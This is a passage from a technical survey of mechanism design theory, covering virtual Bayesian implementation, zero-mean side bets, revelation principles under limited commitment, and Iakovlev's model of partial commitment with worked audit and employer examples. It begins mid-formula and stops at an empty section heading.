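$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(y(t),t)\mid t_i\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(x(t),t)\mid t_i\big]\quad\text{for every } t_i.$$

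These inequalities resemble Mookherjee and Reichelstein's conditions for a flag, except that $x$ need not be related to $f$. The principal applies $f$ most of the time and $x$ with small probability, and lets agent $i$ replace $x$ with $y$. At least one of agent $i$'s types gains from doing so if the agents misreport according to $\alpha$, and no type gains if they are honest. Serrano and Vohra prove that, when no type is ever totally indifferent, a rule is virtually implementable in pure strategies if and only if it is incentive-compatible and virtually monotonic.

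Their main example is the vote with common values, where Palfrey and Srivastava showed that exact implementation fails. All three voters want the option that the majority of their types favor, and each voter's type favors $b$ with probability 0.8. For virtual implementation, let $x$ choose the majority's option with probability 0.96 and the other option with probability 0.04, and let $y$ always choose $b$.

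| Voter's type | $x$, if all are honest | $y$ | $x$, if all always report $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors $a$ | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.629 |
| Favors $b$ | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.923 |

No voter gains by replacing $x$ with $y$ when everyone is honest, but both types gain when everyone always reports $b$, so the bad equilibrium disappears. Serrano and Vohra find that the same $x$ and $y$ work against every way of misreporting, so every incentive-compatible rule in the example is virtually implementable.

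But only constant rules are measurable here. Before learning anything about the others, both types prefer $b$, and with two options they therefore rank all lotteries identically. If the voters in a finite mechanism choose their messages without regard to their types, the messages carry no information, and every voter wants to make $b$ as likely as possible. The resulting game is finite and has no private information, so it has a Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. The same strategies are an equilibrium of the mechanism, and the outcome does not depend on anyone's type.

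Serrano and Vohra's mechanism avoids this problem by using infinitely many messages. If at least two agents depart from the default messages, the agent who names the highest integer can shift the outcome toward an alternative he likes, so an agent could always gain by naming a higher integer. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, repeat a standard objection to such mechanisms, that an agent has no best reply to an opponent who might name any integer. A principal who uses finite mechanisms and counts mixed equilibria therefore needs measurability.

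Adding a third option $c$ that is worthless to everyone would separate the voters' types. The mechanism could then offer each voter a choice between $a$ for sure and a lottery with a 30% chance of $b$ and a 70% chance of $c$. A voter who favors $a$ expects 0.36 from $a$ and 0.19 from the lottery, while one who favors $b$ expects 0.04 from $a$ and 0.29 from the lottery, so the two types choose differently. Serrano and Vohra call an environment type-diverse if all of an agent's types differ in this way, and prove that every incentive-compatible rule is then virtually implementable in pure strategies. With at least three alternatives, almost every environment is type-diverse.

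Duggan (1997), in *Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, likewise found incentive compatibility "necessary and almost sufficient". Serrano and Vohra (2001), in *Some Limitations of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, describe an exception, an environment in which only constant rules are virtually implementable.

### When the principal does not know the agents' beliefs

These results assume that the principal knows what each type believes about the others. In *Robust virtual implementation*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) require a single mechanism to work whatever the agents believe about each other. Each agent must then find it optimal to report honestly whatever the others' types are, provided that the others report honestly. The rule must also give the same outcome for any two types that might behave identically in every mechanism under some beliefs.

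In their example, each of $I$ agents has a type $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1 and values an object at

$$\theta_i+\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}\theta_j.$$

A mechanism can separate the types if $|\gamma|<1/(I-1)$, and otherwise it cannot separate any of them. For example, with three agents and $\gamma=1/2$, an agent of type $\theta$ who believes that both others are of type $1-\theta$ values the object at 1, whatever $\theta$ is. Every type might therefore have the same preferences and send the same messages.

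If $\gamma=1/4$, an agent's value is between $\theta$ and $\theta+1/2$. Types more than 1/2 apart must then have different values, and a mechanism can make them choose differently. Once these choices narrow each agent's type to a range of 1/2, the uncertain part of the value shrinks to 1/4. Repeating this step shrinks it to 1/8, and so on, until the mechanism can separate any two types.

In this example, one number summarizes how everyone's types affect an agent. Bergemann and Morris find that in such settings, under a weak further condition, direct mechanisms can achieve robust virtual implementation whenever any mechanism can. The strong dependence between values causes the difficulty, and extra messages do not remove it.

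Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2013), in *Robust virtual implementation*, object that the negative result depends on two types having exactly the same preferences. The beliefs under which this happens have measure zero, and if the principal can rule them out, every rule meets the measurability requirement. But the remaining types may have almost the same preferences, so the lotteries that separate them may give them very little reason to choose correctly.

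### Side bets that average zero

Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism and Serrano and Vohra's both ask for more than a single report of each agent's type. With payments, a principal can often do without the extra messages. Whitmeyer proves that for any equilibrium of any finite mechanism in which every type is willing to take part, and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest and which pays the principal within $\varepsilon$ of the original amount. The result needs these assumptions:

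- Agents have private values, and their types are independent and finite in number.
- The principal knows the prior and can use payments of any size.
- Money enters everyone's payoff additively, so agents are neutral toward monetary risk.
- For any two types of an agent, the difference between their utilities is not the same for every outcome.

The last assumption rules out two types that rank every combination of lottery and payment identically.

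The proof starts from a direct mechanism in which honesty is strictly better than any lie when the others are honest. Suppose there are two agents with types 0 and 1, and let $p_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ is of type 1. Write $\phi_i(r_i)$ for $1-p_i$ if he reports 1 and $-p_i$ if he reports 0. The principal adds a side bet in which agent 1 receives $\kappa_1\phi_1(r_1)\phi_2(r_2)$ and agent 2 pays $\kappa_2\phi_1(r_1)\phi_2(r_2)$. If agent 2 is honest, then

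$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_2]=p_2(1-p_2)+(1-p_2)(-p_2)=0,$$

so agent 1 expects nothing from the bet whatever he reports, and the same is true of agent 2 when agent 1 is honest. The bet changes their incentives only if someone reports the types with the wrong frequencies.

The small first-price auction of d'Aspremont and colleagues shows how this removes a bad equilibrium. Two buyers each value the object at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the original auction lets them bid 0 or 2/3. A buyer with value 1 is then indifferent between the two bids when his rival is honest. Lowering the high bid to 0.6 makes him strictly prefer it, and honest bidding then earns the seller 0.45. There is still a bad equilibrium in which both buyers always bid 0, because a buyer with value 1 gets 0.5 on average from bidding 0 and only 0.4 from bidding 0.6.

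We now add a side bet with $\kappa_1=\kappa_2=0.4$. When the bids match, $\phi_1\phi_2$ is 1/4, so buyer 2 pays 0.1 to buyer 1. When they differ, it is −1/4, so buyer 1 pays 0.1 to buyer 2. Let $h$ be the probability that the rival bids 0.6.

| Gain from bidding 0.6 instead of 0 | Without the bet | With the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1, value 1 | $-0.1+0.3h$ | $-0.3+0.7h$ |
| Buyer 1, value 0 | $-0.6+0.3h$ | $-0.8+0.7h$ |
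| Buyer 2, value 1 | $-0.1+0.3h$ | $0.1-0.1h$ |
| Buyer 2, value 0 | $-0.6+0.3h$ | $-0.4-0.1h$ |

When buyers are honest, $h=1/2$, and the two columns agree at that value. With the bet, a buyer with value 0 never bids 0.6, so $h$ is at most 1/2 for both buyers. Buyer 2 then gains by bidding 0.6 when his value is 1, so he is honest. Buyer 1 therefore faces $h=1/2$ and is honest too. This makes honesty the only equilibrium, even when mixed strategies are allowed.

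The same bet works for any high bid between 1/2 and 2/3, so the seller can bring her guarantee as close as she likes to 1/2, the amount the original auction earns in its good equilibrium. Neither buyer pays more than 0.1 on the bet, whereas d'Aspremont and colleagues' stronger construction needed unlimited side payments.

For the general case, Whitmeyer needs two more steps. Lowering the high bid made honesty strictly optimal in the auction. In general, the principal can do this by running, with a small probability, a mechanism that shifts the chances of the outcomes by $\eta\,w_i(r_i)$ after agent $i$'s report and charges him $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|w_i(r_i)\|^2$. With one agent, honesty then beats a lie by

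$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\|w_i(t_i)-w_i(r_i)\|^2,$$

and with $n$ agents Whitmeyer divides the shifts and charges by $n$. When agents have more than two types, he pairs the reports of different agents and adds a bet for each pair. He then raises the stakes until no dishonest equilibrium can survive, in proportion to $K$ for one agent and to $K^2$ for the others. The principal has to cover the difference between the stakes, though it averages zero when everyone is honest.

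A pessimist and an optimist can thus get almost the same payoff from direct mechanisms, and neither could do better with other finite mechanisms that every type is willing to join. This is consistent with Whitmeyer's converse to the revelation principle, because the principal in those examples cannot use payments.

Large stakes are risky if the principal is wrong about the prior. Suppose high values in the small auction have probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. With a stake of 0.1, honesty is still an equilibrium. With a stake of 1, if buyer 2 has value 1, he would lose 0.32 on average by bidding 0.6 instead of 0 against an honest rival, so he would bid 0. Agents must also be able to pay when they lose, even though they expect to break even.

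### When every type has the same preferences

If only one agent has private information, the side bets are unnecessary, because honesty is the only equilibrium once every type strictly prefers it to any lie. The principal therefore only needs to break ties, which small lotteries can do whenever the agent's types have different preferences over lotteries.

If all types have the same preferences, there may be no mechanism that gets close to a direct mechanism's outcome in every equilibrium. Suppose an agency decides whether to give a project a small, medium or large budget. The manager's utility is 0 from a small budget, 1 from a medium one and 2 from a large one, whatever the state. The state is A or B with equal probability, and only the manager observes it. The agency gets 1 from a medium budget in state A or from a small or large budget in state B, and 0 otherwise. It commits to a direct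 mechanism that sets a medium budget if the manager reports A and tosses a coin between small and large if he reports B.

The manager gets 1 on average from either report, so honesty is an equilibrium, and it gives the agency 1. Always reporting A and tossing a coin to choose the report are also equilibria, and each gives the agency 1/2. Reporting the wrong state every time is another equilibrium, and it gives the agency 0. Making one report slightly more attractive doesn't help, because the manager would then send that report in both states.

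The same argument applies to any full-commitment mechanism with one agent whose types rank all lotteries identically. A message that is best for one type is best for all, so if any equilibrium exists, there is one in which every type sends the same message. Requiring the agent to use at least two messages does not help, because if two messages are tied for best, he can choose between them at random, regardless of his type, and the principal learns nothing. Her guarantee is therefore at most her no-communication payoff, whichever way she counts equilibria. With several agents, the argument about the voters gives the same conclusion for finite mechanisms if each agent has private values and his types all have the same preferences.

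If these types' utilities for outcomes differ only by a constant, payments cannot separate them either, because the types also rank every combination of lottery and payment identically. Evidence can separate them, as with the diploma that only graduates can show. Banerjee and colleagues study agents who all know the state and whose preferences may be the same in every state. They show that a principal who can use payments can fully implement a rule, whatever the agents' preferences, exactly when any two states with different outcomes also differ in some agent's evidence.

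In Iakovlev's one-agent model there is no evidence and the agent's preferences do not depend on the state, so a principal can improve her guarantee only by giving up full commitment.

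## Partial commitment and the worst non-trivial equilibrium

A principal without full commitment cannot rely on the standard revelation principle, because an agent may prefer to lie if the principal could use an honest report against him.

### Revelation principles under limited commitment

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, showed that with a single agent, the principal can still use a direct mechanism in which honesty is an optimal strategy for the agent, but the agent may still lie with positive probability.

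Their example has an employer and a worker, who is equally likely to be inefficient or efficient. Working at speed $y$ costs an inefficient worker $y^2/5$ and brings the employer $10y-y^2$. It costs an efficient worker $y^2/6$ and brings the employer $10y-y^2/4$. The employer can commit to a wage for each report but not to a speed, which she chooses after the report as she then thinks best.

If she sets wages that make both types honest, she will then choose a speed of 5 for an inefficient worker and 20 for an efficient one. The efficient worker admits his type only if he earns at least 67.5. Her average payoff is 26.25, less than the 27.2 she would get by paying everyone 12.8 without asking their type.

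The employer does better with a wage of 5 for the report "inefficient" and 20 for "efficient". In one equilibrium, the efficient worker is honest and the inefficient one lies half the time. After the report "efficient", the employer believes there is a 1/3 chance that the worker is inefficient, so she sets a speed of only 10. An inefficient worker gets $5-25/5=0$ from honesty and $20-100/5=0$ from lying, so he is willing to randomize. The employer's payoff is 27.5. If she could commit to the speeds as well as the wages, she would get about 40.1.

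The employer can also gain by receiving less information. In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2003), the worker reports to a device, which then sends the employer a message. The device always passes on "efficient", but it turns "inefficient" into "efficient" about 20% of the time. With suitable wages, both types report honestly and the employer gets about 28.7. When the worker speaks to her directly, he randomizes only if he is indifferent between the two messages. With the device, he only has to like the mixture of messages that follows an honest report at least as much as what would follow a false one.

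Evans and Reiche (2007), in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, state precisely that the 2001 result applies to incentive-efficient equilibria. An equilibrium is incentive-efficient if no equilibrium of any mechanism gives the principal more while giving each type of the agent the same payoff. For each one, some direct mechanism has an equilibrium that gives every type the same payoff and the principal at least as much.

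To see why, suppose there are two types and five messages. The principal's beliefs after the five messages, weighted by how often each message is sent, average to the prior. Two of these beliefs, with suitable weights, also average to the prior. The agent can therefore use only the two corresponding messages, with both types scaling their probability of sending a given message by the same factor. This leaves the principal's beliefs after those messages unchanged, so her responses are the same and the messages are still optimal for the agent. If the change lowered the principal's payoff, a small change in the opposite direction would raise it, and the original equilibrium would not have been incentive-efficient. We can name the two remaining messages after the two types, but this argument doesn't guarantee that the agent reports honestly.

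The result does not generally extend to several agents. Evans and Reiche restore it when only one agent has private information and everyone can make payments in advance. They also give an example with two privately informed agents, each with two types, in which one agent needs three messages.

In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2022) study a principal who deals with the same agent over several periods and can commit only to the current period's rules. The agent reports privately to the mechanism, which produces an outcome and a public message. Doval and Skreta prove that the reports can always be types and the public messages beliefs about the agent's type. The agent reports honestly, and any belief the mechanism announces is the one the principal should hold.

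In the employer's problem, the device's two messages would be "certainly inefficient" and "inefficient with probability 0.17". The first occurs about 40% of the time and the second about 60%, so the probability of inefficiency averages to the prior of 1/2, as Bayes' rule requires. As part of the mechanism, the principal therefore chooses how much she will learn. Besides satisfying the usual constraints on honesty and participation, she has to check that her later decisions will be optimal given what she has learned.

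Doval and Skreta used these tools to overturn an earlier result about a seller who has two periods to sell one durable good. Posted prices were optimal under the older restriction that the seller hears the buyer's message directly. Without that restriction, the seller can do better by combining posted prices with a form of rationing.

All these results reproduce an equilibrium that the principal has chosen. But with the employer's wages of 5 and 20, both types saying "efficient" is also an equilibrium. She then learns nothing and sets a speed of 8, which leaves an inefficient worker with 7.2 and an efficient one with about 9.3. Neither could get more than 5 by saying "inefficient", whatever she then believed. Her payoff is 20, well below the 27.2 she could have had without asking.

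### Iakovlev's model

Iakovlev lets the principal choose how far to commit, and judges her choice by the worst equilibrium in which the agent uses at least two messages. There are finitely many states, and state $\theta$ has probability $\rho(\theta)$. The set of messages is also finite and at least as large as the set of states. The agent observes the state and sends a message, and the principal then takes an action $a$ between 0 and 1.

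The agent's utility $u_A(a)$ depends only on the action and is continuous and strictly increasing, with $u_A(0)=0$ and $u_A(1)=1$. For example, a bank facing an audit wants a high score whether or not it deserves one. The principal's utility $u_P(a,\theta)$ also depends on the state. It is continuous and lies between 0 and 1. Action 0 is best for her in some state, and action 1 is best in another.

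In a mechanism $Q=(\pi,\chi)$, the action $\pi_m$ planned for message $m$ binds the principal with probability $\chi$, and otherwise she follows her own response $\sigma_P(m)$. If we write $u_A$ of a random action for its expected utility, the agent expects

$$U_A(m)=\chi\,u_A(\pi_m)+(1-\chi)\,u_A\big(\sigma_P(m)\big)$$

from message $m$. A reporting strategy $\sigma_A$ and a response $\sigma_P$ form a non-trivial equilibrium if they meet three conditions:

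- In every state, the agent sends only messages that maximize $U_A(m)$.
- After every message in use, the uncommitted principal takes actions that maximize her expected utility, given the belief she forms by Bayes' rule.
- No message has probability 1.

The state does not appear in $U_A(m)$, so the agent's best messages are the same in every state. If he uses two messages, they must give him the same payoff. Iakovlev also assumes that after an unused message, the uncommitted principal would take the worst action for the agent.

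Let $\mathcal E(Q)$ be the set of non-trivial equilibria of $Q$. In an equilibrium $E=(\sigma_A,\sigma_P)$, the principal's payoff is

$$V(Q,E)=\sum_{\theta,m}\rho(\theta)\,\sigma_A(m\mid\theta)\Big(\chi\,\mathbb E_{\pi_m}[u_P(a,\theta)]+(1-\chi)\,\mathbb E_{\sigma_P(m)}[u_P(a,\theta)]\Big).$$

For $\chi<1$, a payoff $v$ is worst-case $\chi$-implementable if some plan $\pi$ makes it the guarantee,

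$$v=\inf_{E\in\mathcal E(Q)}V(Q,E)\qquad\text{with } Q=(\pi,\chi).$$

For $\chi=1$, Iakovlev instead calls a payoff worst-case 1-implementable if it is the limit of payoffs that are worst-case $\chi_n$-implementable for some commitment probabilities $\chi_n$ approaching 1. Such a payoff need not be the guarantee of any mechanism with full commitment. Iakovlev uses this virtual notion of implementation because guarantees can jump when $\chi$ reaches 1. The best guarantee, $V^*$, is the supremum of all these payoffs.

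If a mechanism has no non-trivial equilibrium, Iakovlev assigns it the no-communication payoff

$$V_B=\max_{a}\sum_\theta\rho(\theta)\,u_P(a,\theta).$$

This can overstate the mechanism's value, because the committed plan may force the principal to take a worse action than she would choose without information. But it does not inflate $V^*$, since she can always get $V_B$ by ignoring the agent.

### The best equilibrium

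A principal who could pick the equilibrium would need only direct mechanisms with full commitment. Given any equilibrium under partial commitment, she can instead commit fully to the mixture $\chi\pi_m+(1-\chi)\sigma_P(m)$ after each message. The agent then faces the same choice, and the outcomes are the same. The standard revelation principle turns this into a direct mechanism with an honest equilibrium.

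Because the agent's preferences don't depend on the state, he is honest only if every report gives him the same expected utility, which we can call $u$. Let

$$\gamma_\theta(u)=u_P\big(u_A^{-1}(u),\theta\big)$$

be the principal's payoff in state $\theta$ from the action that gives the agent exactly $u$. She can also use a lottery over actions that gives him $u$ on average. The best such lottery earns her $\gamma^{co}_\theta(u)$, where $\gamma^{co}_\theta$ is the concave envelope of $\gamma_\theta$, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below it. Once she has fixed $u$, she can choose the best lottery for each state separately. Her best equilibrium payoff is therefore

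$$\overline V=\max_{u\in[0,1]}\sum_\theta\rho(\theta)\,\gamma^{co}_\theta(u),$$

which is Iakovlev's Proposition 1.

If every $\gamma_\theta$ is concave, each equals its envelope. A single action then achieves the maximum in all states, so $\overline V=V_B$ and the agent's information is worthless to the principal. She can gain from it only if a lottery is useful in some state.

Iakovlev illustrates this with an audit company that gives a bank a score $a$. The company's payoff is $a$ if the bank has high standards and $1-a$ if it has low standards. The bank is risk-averse, with utility $\sqrt a$, and has high standards with probability 0.4. Without communication, the company gives a score of 0 and gets an expected payoff of 0.6.

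Here $\gamma_h(u)=u^2$ is convex with envelope $u$, while $\gamma_l(u)=1-u^2$ is concave. The company therefore maximizes $0.4u+0.6(1-u^2)$, which gives $u=1/3$ and a payoff of 2/3. A bank that reports low standards gets a score of 1/9 for sure, while one that reports high standards gets 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. The lottery has a higher average score, but the bank is just risk-averse enough to be indifferent between the two reports.

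### Full discretion and full commitment

The audit plan gives the company 2/3 only if the bank reports honestly, and an indifferent bank has no reason to do so. It could choose its report by tossing a coin, which would give the company 0.556. It could also lie every time, in which case a bank with high standards would score 1/9 and a bank with low standards would score 1/3 on average, and the company would get only 0.444. Both strategies use two messages, so excluding equilibria with a single message does not rule out either one.

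Iakovlev's Lemma 2 shows that with $\chi=1$ or $\chi=0$, the principal's guarantee is never more than $V_B$.

Full commitment works like the manager's budget. If several messages are tied for best, the agent can choose among them at random, and the principal then earns at most $V_B$. If only one message is best, there is no non-trivial equilibrium.

With no commitment, the model becomes a game of cheap talk, in which messages bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. If the agent picks his messages at random, independently of the state, the principal learns nothing and takes the same action after every message. The agent then has no reason to prefer one message to another, so this is an equilibrium, usually called a babbling equilibrium, and it gives the principal $V_B$.

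Under partial commitment, the principal can eliminate babbling with two messages. Suppose her best action given the prior is unique, and her plan treats the agent better after one message than after the other. If the messages carried no information, her uncommitted response would be the same after both, so the agent would always send the one the plan favors. He will use both only if her uncommitted response favors the other message by enough to make up the difference. This requires the two messages to lead her to different beliefs, so his reports must be informative.

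### An example with reversed labels

In Iakovlev's simplest example, the state is low or high, and the messages are "low" and "high". The agent's utility equals the action. An uncommitted principal who believes that the state is high with probability $\mu$ takes the action $a(\mu)$, where $a$ is strictly increasing, with $a(0)=0$ and $a(1)=1$. The plan binds her with probability 1/2 and prescribes action 0 after "low" and action 1 after "high".

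Write $\mu_{\text{low}}$ and $\mu_{\text{high}}$ for her beliefs after the two messages. If the agent uses both, they must be equally good for him:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\,a(\mu_{\text{low}})=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\,a(\mu_{\text{high}}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a(\mu_{\text{low}})-a(\mu_{\text{high}})=1.$$

Actions lie between 0 and 1, so the difference can be 1 only if $a(\mu_{\text{low}})=1$ and $a(\mu_{\text{high}})=0$. The principal must then be certain that the state is high when she hears "low" and that it is low when she hears "high". The agent therefore reveals the state completely in the only non-trivial equilibrium, but with the labels reversed. Iakovlev calls this the Socrates effect.

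The principal learns everything but may not benefit. Suppose her payoff is $1-(a-\theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is 0 in the low state and 1 in the high state, so that $a(\mu)=\mu$. She gets 1 when she is free to act and 0 when the plan binds her, because she then takes exactly the wrong action. Her guarantee is 1/2, but without any communication she would get at least 3/4. No other mechanism could help her either, because both functions $\gamma_\theta$ are concave here and $\overline V=V_B$.

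The equilibrium also depends on the exact commitment probability. If $\chi$ is above 1/2, "high" is always the better message, and no non-trivial equilibrium exists. If $\chi$ is below 1/2, full separation fails, because "low" would give the agent $1-\chi$ and "high" only $\chi$. With $\chi=0.4$, the two uncommitted actions must differ by 2/3. If both states are equally likely and $a(\mu)=\mu$, her beliefs after "low" and "high" could be 5/6 and 1/6, or 1 and 1/3, or many other pairs. More discretion therefore makes the reports she receives less informative and allows several equilibria.

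When lotteries are useful, partial commitment can raise the guarantee above $V_B$. Return to the bank with utility $\sqrt a$, but let the audit company's payoff be $1-(a-\theta)^2$, with $\theta=1$ for high standards. (With Iakovlev's linear payoffs, the company would give the same extreme score for many different beliefs, so the bank's strategy would not be unique.) High standards now have probability 1/4. Suppose the company commits with probability 0.9 to the following plan:

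- After "low", it gives a score of 2/3 with probability 0.4 and a score of 0 otherwise.
- After "high", it gives a score of about 0.19 for sure.

Under the committed plan, the exact score after "high" gives the bank 1/9 more utility than the lottery after "low". Since commitment is nine times as likely as discretion, the uncommitted response must favor "low" by one unit of utility to offset this. That again forces complete separation with reversed labels, so banks with high standards say "low" and get the lottery. The company's guarantee is about 0.830, compared with 0.8125 without communication and about 0.842 in the best equilibrium of any mechanism. The committed plan can be nearly optimal here because, when $\chi$ is high, a small difference between its two branches is enough to balance the uncommitted response.

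### If everyone sends the same message

These guarantees exclude pooling, in which the agent sends the same message in every state. In the example with $\chi=1/2$, suppose he always says "high". The principal learns nothing, and his payoff is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,a(\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the prior probability of the high state. If he said "low" instead, the committed plan would give him nothing and the uncommitted principal at most 1, so he would get no more than 1/2. Always saying "high" is therefore an equilibrium whatever the principal would believe after hearing "low".

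The agent is also better off in this equilibrium than in the separating one, where his payoff is 1/2 in both states. "High" gives him at least 1/2 however the uncommitted principal responds, and "low" never gives him more than 1/2, so "low" is weakly dominated, yet the separating equilibrium requires him to send it whenever the state is high.

The principal can avoid the dominance by slightly reducing the difference between her committed actions, though this makes the reports somewhat less informative. But pooling on "high" is still an equilibrium after such a small change, and the agent still prefers it.

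The same problem affects the audit company. If every bank says "high", the bank's utility is 0.444, compared with 0.394 in the separating equilibrium. The company gets 0.809, which is less than the 0.8125 it could get by asking nothing.

Every mechanism in the model has a pooling equilibrium. In it, the agent always sends the message that the committed plan rewards most, and the uncommitted principal responds to any other message with the action the agent likes least. The agent then has no reason to deviate, and the principal's payoff is at most $V_B$ because her actions don't depend on the state. If the worst case included pooling equilibria, the best guarantee would be $V_B$ at every level of commitment.

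Iakovlev concedes that these mechanisms cannot eliminate pooling and presents the results as an improvement on it. To support leaving pooling out, he cites experimental evidence of an "aversion to pooling strategies".

The evidence comes from *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003). In the experiment, a sender saw a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver wanted the action to match the number, and the sender wanted it to be $d$ higher. With $d=4$, theory predicts that messages will carry no information. In 580 rounds, however, the correlation was 0.39 between numbers and messages and 0.54 between messages and actions. Players in a 31-round session showed no clear sign of learning to behave as the theory predicts.

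This is good evidence that people reveal more than equilibrium predicts, but it supports Iakovlev's assumption only in part. Cai and Wang's subjects had no committed plan to consider. If the receiver ignored the messages, a sender lost nothing by being informative, whereas in Iakovlev's example an agent who says "low" gives up the reward the plan gives for "high". Some of Cai and Wang's senders also told the truth, while Iakovlev's mechanism needs agents in the high state to say "low". Despite the extra information, the receivers averaged 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they would have expected in the uninformative equilibrium, because they trusted the messages too much.

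Theoretical arguments for informative equilibria do not obviously carry over either. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) use weak dominance and learning to select informative equilibria in cheap-talk games where players must use monotonic strategies. In Iakovlev's example, weak dominance favors pooling because it rules out the message "low".

Iakovlev mentions two other ways to exclude pooling. One is to count only equilibria in which the messages carry some information. Full commitment still fails under this rule, because an agent who is indifferent between messages can make them as close to uninformative as he likes. But the rule assumes that the agent will reveal something, which a pessimistic principal may doubt.

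The other is to use Joseph Farrell's neologism-proofness criterion. This criterion rejects an equilibrium if some group of types could gain by announcing "we are the types in this group" and being believed, while no other type would want to make the same announcement. Pooling passes this test in the unperturbed model because all types have the same preferences, so they would all want to make any announcement that helped one of them. Iakovlev reports that the criterion can replace the ban on pooling in a perturbed version of the model. In the unperturbed model, a guarantee above $V_B$ is useful only to a principal who has an independent reason to expect the agent not to send the same message in every state.

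## The virtual revelation principle

When its plan was binding with probability 0.9, the audit company was guaranteed about 0.830, while the best equilibrium of any mechanism would have given it 0.842. The company can make this difference as small as it likes by raising the probability that the plan is binding and adjusting the plan as that probability rises. The general result is the first half of Iakovlev's Proposition 5, which he calls virtual revelation.

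The proposition combines a mechanism $Q'=(\pi',\chi')$ that limits how the agent can report with a full-commitment plan $\pi$ that has the same messages. The supportable strategies of $Q'$, written $\Sigma(Q')$, are the reporting strategies that occur in at least one of its non-trivial equilibria. Under $\pi$, every message gives the agent the same expected utility $u$, so the plan is incentive-compatible but does not limit his reports. According to the proposition, the principal can get arbitrarily close to the outcomes of $\pi$ while the agent is limited to the strategies in $\Sigma(Q')$.

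Let $w(Q)$ be the set of payoff pairs, the agent's and the principal's, that arise in non-trivial equilibria of $Q$. Let $V(\pi,\sigma_A)$ be the principal's payoff if $\pi$ always binds her and the agent reports according to $\sigma_A$, and let

$$w(\pi,\Sigma)=\{(u,\;V(\pi,\sigma_A)) : \sigma_A\in\Sigma\}.$$

If $\Sigma=\Sigma(Q')$ for some mechanism $Q'$, then there are mechanisms $Q_1,Q_2,\dots$ with

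$$\lim_{n\to\infty} w(Q_n)=w(\pi,\Sigma).$$

Closeness between sets means the same here as in Whitmeyer's condition on scores, so the lowest payoffs converge too. The principal can therefore bring her guarantee as close as she likes to her worst payoff from $\pi$ over the strategies in $\Sigma$.

The standard revelation principle turns an arbitrary mechanism into a direct one, whereas Iakovlev's result turns a simple full-commitment plan into the more complicated mechanism that the principal would actually use. She can calculate with the simple plan as long as she assumes that the agent will pick the strategy in $\Sigma$ that is worst for her. If honesty is the only strategy in $\Sigma$, the plan is an incentive-compatible direct mechanism, and in every non-trivial equilibrium she can count on nearly the payoff that the plan gives her when the agent is honest.

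Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, used "virtual" to mean approximating a single rule. Iakovlev's principal instead approximates a set of outcomes, one for each strategy in $\Sigma$. She can't use Whitmeyer's method for making honesty the only equilibrium of a direct mechanism, because that method requires payments and types with different preferences.

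### Keeping the agent's strategies fixed

Write $c_m$ for the utility that the committed plan gives the agent after message $m$, and $r_m$ for the utility he gets from the uncommitted principal's response. If he uses both $m$ and $m'$ in equilibrium, they must be equally good for him, so

$$\frac{\chi}{1-\chi}\,(c_m-c_{m'})=r_{m'}-r_m.$$

He must also have no reason to switch to a message $k$ that he doesn't use. The uncommitted principal would respond to $k$ with the worst action for him, which gives him zero, so this condition is

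$$\frac{\chi}{1-\chi}\,(c_k-c_m)\le r_m.$$

The plan and the commitment probability affect these conditions only through differences in committed utility multiplied by $\chi/(1-\chi)$, so two mechanisms with the same scaled differences have the same non-trivial equilibria. A difference of 1 when $\chi=1/2$ has the same effect as a difference of 1/9 when $\chi=0.9$ or 1/99 when $\chi=0.99$. As $\chi$ rises, the principal can shrink the differences without changing how the agent can report.

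Iakovlev's proof uses this fact to adjust the plan and the commitment probability together. One way to make the adjustment is to combine $\pi$ and $Q'$. Suppose $\chi'<1$, choose any $\chi$ between $\chi'$ and 1, and let

$$\lambda=\frac{1-\chi}{1-\chi'}.$$

With probability $1-\lambda$, the principal carries out $\pi$. With probability $\lambda$, she runs $Q'$, which leaves her free to act with probability $1-\chi'$. Overall, she is free with probability $\lambda(1-\chi')=1-\chi$, so this is a mechanism with commitment probability $\chi$. The agent doesn't know which case he is in when he sends his message.

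If message $m$ gives him $U'(m)$ in $Q'$, it gives him

$$(1-\lambda)\,u+\lambda\,U'(m)$$

in the combined mechanism. The first term is the same for every message, so he ranks the messages exactly as he does in $Q'$. This includes unused messages, because the uncommitted principal would respond to them in the same way in both mechanisms. When she is free to act, she also draws the same conclusions from the messages he does use. The combined mechanism and $Q'$ therefore have the same non-trivial equilibria, and the supportable strategies are still $\Sigma$.

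In an equilibrium $E$ in which the agent follows $\sigma_A$, the principal's payoff is

$$(1-\lambda)\,V(\pi,\sigma_A)+\lambda\,V(Q',E).$$

Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this is within $\lambda$ of $V(\pi,\sigma_A)$. The agent's utility is likewise within $\lambda$ of $u$. These bounds hold for all the equilibria at once, and $\lambda$ goes to zero as $\chi$ approaches 1, which proves the proposition.

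$Q'$ may be a bad mechanism for the principal, but she needs it only to restrict the agent's reports, and she runs it so rarely that its effect on her payoff disappears in the limit. Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism for private information similarly uses a small chance of a menu of lotteries. Their menu separates types with different preferences, whereas here all types have the same preferences and the principal's discretion gives the agent a reason to make his messages informative.

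### What the plan must satisfy

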